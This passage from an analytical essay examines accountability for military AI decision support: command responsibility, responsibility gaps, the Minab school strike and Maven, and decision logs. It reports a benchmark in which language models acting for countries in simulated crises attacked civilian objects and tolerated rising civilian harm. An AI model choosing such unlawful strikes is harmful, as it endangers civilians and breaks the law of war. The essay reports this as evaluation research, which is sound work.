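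Wilcox and Metcalf also advise units to "break" models in training so that officers see how the models fail. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a test of a similar approach with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare automation failures in training checked the system's advice more carefully, though still not completely.

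A headquarters could also use seeding to learn whether its reviewers help. If trainers hide 20 errors in an exercise and the staff repair eight, the repair rate is 40%. That is too low to raise accuracy in the earlier example, with a 90% accurate AI and 5% wrong overrides. The trainers must also count the good answers that the staff reject, because officers who expect planted errors may start to see errors where there are none. The planted errors should resemble real ones, which at Leavenworth included losses that favoured the officers' own side.

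**Practising without AI.** Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode, who argues that operators should train with and without automation so that they know when to overrule it and can carry on if it fails. This is a recommendation rather than a trial result. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that such training should have officers practise working out the enemy's intentions and revising a failing plan, because mental skills are most at risk. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that commanders should record their reasoning, have colleagues challenge it and keep a paper method ready. An army could test the benefit by giving some staffs one AI-free exercise a month and, after a year, comparing how all the staffs perform without the software.

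Asking a second model for advice is a useful check only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A headquarters would get a more independent check from different evidence or a different method, such as a route planner, a supply table or a patrol sent to look at a bridge.

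## Who is accountable for a decision made with AI

Even a good check will miss some errors, and someone has to answer for the result. In the US Army that person is the commander, who remains responsible for everything the command does or fails to do, no matter who did the work or what software they used. The rule is settled, but "responsible" can mean having to explain a decision, losing a post over it or standing trial for it. AI causes the most difficulty with trials.

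### Command responsibility and its limits

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict commanders for crimes that their subordinates committed. An American military commission helped establish the doctrine in 1945 by convicting the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known modern version, although the United States has not joined the court. Prosecutors must prove that a military commander:

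- had effective control over forces that committed a crime, and that the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly;
- knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to do so; and
- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

This test works well for a colonel who does nothing after reading reports that a company is shooting prisoners. It works less well if software labels a building as an ammunition store, a captain approves a strike on it in 20 seconds, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

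The captain may not have committed a crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and the captain thought the building held ammunition. Software cannot commit a crime either. If no subordinate committed a crime, a court has nothing to hold the captain's superior responsible for.

It is also hard to say what the superior should have known. If a headquarters approves 340 strikes a day and 1% of its targets are misidentified, the commander can expect three or four wrong strikes a day without knowing which ones. The law requires only feasible precautions, so much depends on whether a reasonable check would have found the error. If nobody can reconstruct why the software ranked the building so highly, prosecutors will struggle to show what a careful officer would have noticed. The software's good record may even help the defence, because it makes trusting the recommendation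 look reasonable.

Mistaken strikes seldom led to prosecutions even before AI, though AI may make such cases harder to prosecute. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

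### Four views of who should answer

Some philosophers argue that AI can leave nobody to blame, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor control. Developers cannot predict everything a learning system will do, the officer using it cannot see how it reached its answer, and the commander may never have seen the case. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, traces the term "responsibility gap" for this problem to Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on learning machines.

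Critics reply that using an unpredictable tool is itself a decision. Gunners cannot foresee where each shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and must answer for firing close to a hospital. This reply works best when somebody has measured how often the software is wrong. If nobody has, the officials who fielded it can answer for taking a risk of unknown size, but some people will feel that this still leaves nobody to blame for a particular death.

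Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into gaps in four things: blame for harm, the ability to explain one's actions to those affected, the duty of officials to account to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. An army can close only some of these gaps. For example, a good record might allow a commander to explain a strike fully even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

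The Pentagon usually answers that there is no accountability gap, because a human decides. Its officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders authorise strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The July 2023 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual likewise places legal duties on people, not on weapons. The best argument for this view is that officers who know they cannot blame the computer have a reason to check its advice.

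But a signature does not show that the person signing could have found the error. An officer who has time to check only a fifth of the software's recommendations can still sign all of them. The rule establishes who must explain the decision, but not whether that person deserves punishment.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, who often had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-panel light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and the operators who misread the situation took much of the blame. A captain with 20 seconds to approve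 a target could be in a similar position.

Operators are sometimes at fault. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, misreported what their equipment had correctly shown. A captain may be able to refuse, ask for a newer image or call a lawyer. Assuming that every operator was helpless would excuse carelessness, so investigators need to establish how much time, information and authority the person had.

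Others would extend responsibility to developers, buyers and senior leaders, because they choose the data, alarm settings, staffing and pace of work long before a captain sees a recommendation. Legal researcher Marta Bo makes part of this argument in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo notes that military planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses and set it to flag old information, and argues that failing to do so could breach the duty to take precautions.

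This approach risks spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. American law also protects many suppliers. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. An army can reduce this risk of diffuse responsibility by giving each person a definite duty, such as keeping a record current or testing a new version of the software. Each person then answers for that duty rather than for a small share of the blame for a death.

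The state can also be responsible when no individual is guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A government could therefore admit a mistaken strike and pay compensation without first finding someone to prosecute.

### What a buyer could find out beforehand

It is fairest to hold developers and buyers responsible for dangers they could have found by testing. Drinkall's benchmark, an early example of such a test, consists of 90 simulated crises in three regions. In each crisis, language models act for the countries involved and choose from a set list of actions over many turns. The models were the ordinary public versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

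Drinkall used four measures. The civilian target rate tracks attacks on civilian objects, and the dual-use target rate tracks attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses. The other two are the average and the highest simulated casualty value, a score for how much civilian harm a model tolerated.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war prohibits, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a buyer who tested only the opening moves would have missed.

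In a real headquarters, officers and lawyers would review such a model's output before a strike. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models' makers released them between May 2024 and spring 2025 and have since replaced them, so the percentages are also poor evidence about software that an army might field in December 2026.

The method still helps decide who is accountable. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A buyer who saw a fourfold difference between models and chose the worse one without extra safeguards could hardly call the harm unforeseeable, and a buyer who did no testing would have to explain why.

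### Which rules reach decision support

The general law of war applies whatever software a staff uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the 2023 edition of its law of war manual requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. Planners who have had a building on a list for years have plenty of time to look it up, which troops under fire may not.

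The best-known American rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, covers little decision-support software. The January 2023 edition requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that finds and ranks targets inside a weapon's fire-control system may fall under the directive. A headquarters program that recommends a target or drafts a plan probably does not, even if an officer acts on its advice within a minute.

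In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, in combat and elsewhere. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People are to remain responsible for developing and using it, and its data sources and methods should be open to audit. These principles are policy, and ignoring them is not in itself a crime.

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put more weight on speed and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from imposing limits stricter than the law. Such terms strengthen the case for holding the military responsible, since a company with less say over how commanders use its model has less control over the results.

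Congress has mostly asked for assessment and reporting. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models and to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. Neither provision settles who is accountable for a bad recommendation.

Some allied rules cover decision support more directly. The British defence ministry's JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, applies to AI across defence and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. NATO's principles include accountability and traceability, but member states have to put them into practice themselves. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. An American-led political declaration from 2023 explicitly covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding.

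On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They argued that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concerns extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets. This fits the weakness in the rules, because Directive 3000.09 requires the most scrutiny for autonomous weapons and largely leaves out software that informs human decisions. The hearing created no new duty, and the testimony does not show how often human approval fails.

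### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a test case for all four views. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base. According to the Asser Institute, the investigative group Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk missile in footage of the attack.

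Sources disagree on the death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in a small partisan outlet that relies mainly on other organisations' reporting.

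Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that the cause may have been outdated targeting data. Two people confirmed to the Washington Post (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the initial investigation pointed to American forces. The building had once been part of the base, but by 2016 it was a school, separated from the base by a wall. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed it as part of the base. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

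A UN fact-finding mission went further in September. According to AP, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

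Lawyers could still disagree about whether the strike was a crime. Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks this failure was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk. The defence would answer that the officers trusted an official record and believed they were attacking a base. A court would need to know what the officers saw, which the military has not published.

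### What is known about AI's role

Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. Bo, citing the New York Times, considered it unlikely that the Claude model used with Maven was the main cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who described the base as a planned target, probably from a list the US military had built over decades and its lawyers could examine. People would normally have reviewed such a target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. AI was used mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the error, since satellite images showed the new walls and an internet search could have found the school.

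In October, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators, in an unpublished report, blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News. If that account is right, it outweighs the March reports, because the investigators had more time and access. But outsiders cannot check the press account against the report, and "overreliance" could mean that officers trusted a recommendation from Maven or that they assumed the software would have flagged an outdated record.

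Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the accounts. It argues that AI turned bad intelligence into a decision faster and left fewer chances to verify it, whether or not it created that intelligence. This is plausible, but it remains an inference until investigators show which programs handled the target and what each one displayed.

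The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since worked with the Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. Commanders have known since Minab that a target record can be a decade out of date, so an officer who trusts an old record without checking it will find it harder to claim surprise.

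### Who has answered for Minab

News reports up to mid-October 2026 do not name anyone the military has charged or disciplined over the strike. The investigation began under a general from outside the chain of command, according to Lawfare. Its findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A Central Command official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

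Other accounts are less favourable to the command. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off ordering the standard intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, an accusation that cites Minab. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg's account in Crust News.

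Several groups had some control over what happened, and an investigator would need different evidence about each.

| Possible point of failure | What the people there could control | What an investigator would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | The record of what the building was | Who had to update it, and who saw the newer evidence |
| Target reviewers | The last checks before the strike | Which images they had, how old these were, and how long the review took |
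| Approving commander | Whether to strike, delay or ask for another check | What warnings reached the commander, and whether more checking was feasible |
| Software office and supplier | Warnings about old or conflicting data | Whether the target passed through Maven, and how Maven was set up |
| Senior leaders | Staffing, pace and rules for protecting civilians | Whether their decisions removed a check that would have caught the error |

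The question about senior leaders is serious. The Pentagon's inspector general found that cuts to work to prevent civilian harm had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately, according to The Intercept (2026). One specialist centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and officials told The Intercept that its remaining staff could not investigate Minab. The military had therefore weakened a safeguard before the war, but this evidence does not establish that a larger centre would have reviewed this target or found the school.

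Under the "human approved" view, responsibility falls first on the commander who authorised the strike. Elish's argument is a reason not to stop there, or with a junior reviewer who trusted the database. The evidence so far fits the wider view best, because the wrong record survived for years and many people handled it. The evidence gives less support to the idea that nobody is responsible, since ordinary tasks such as updating a record and comparing two images could have prevented the strike. The delay in publishing the report is a separate problem, because the public cannot judge who was at fault if the people under investigation, or their superiors, control it.

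### What records can prove afterwards

Armies can make such cases easier to investigate by deciding beforehand what to record. Four measures would help, but each has limits.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | What data, advice and warnings the system displayed, and when | That the data was true or that anyone understood it |
| Named approvers | Who had authority at each stage | That they had a fair chance to find the error |
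| Minimum review time | That approval did not come sooner than the rule allowed | That the officer spent the time checking |
| Authority to stop | That someone had the right and the means to halt the action | That they had reason to, or felt free to |

A useful **decision log** has to record what came before the final approval. For a building on a target list, it would include when someone last confirmed what the building was used for, the date of the newest image, the software's version and settings, its exact recommendation, and any warning on the screen. The original output should be saved because a language model may answer differently when investigators run it again. An army cannot assume that a system keeps even basic logs, since the first NGC2 prototype kept no record of what its users did.

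Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the log. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, a method of linking records. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. This can reveal tampering if someone outside the command holds a copy for comparison, but it cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start, so an unaltered log would still contain the wrong description of the Minab school.

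**Named approvers** prevent people from later claiming that somebody else was in charge. But if the log names only the officer who made the final decision, that officer will become the crumple zone that Elish describes. An army should also name who accepted the data, who approved the software's settings and who decided how many targets the staff would handle each day. Each person should sign only for what they could check.

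A **minimum review time** is easy to enforce but takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 340 targets a day would take about 57 hours, or just over seven shifts of eight hours. The more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war would have taken at least 167 hours, or 21 shifts. Staffs can do much of this work in advance for planned targets, as long as they check again for recent changes. The rule also needs an exception for when troops are in immediate danger, with the reason recorded. An officer can still leave a screen open for ten minutes without reading it, so a log of which images the officer opened would be better evidence of review than the time alone.

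**Authority to stop** a strike means little if using it ends an officer's career. A log might show that a captain could have halted a strike and did not, but not whether the captain saw no problem or feared a colonel's reaction. Recording every stop and its consequences for the officer would provide some evidence of whether such fears are justified. An army could also plant a doubtful target in an exercise, then record who stopped the strike, how long they took and how their superiors treated them afterwards.
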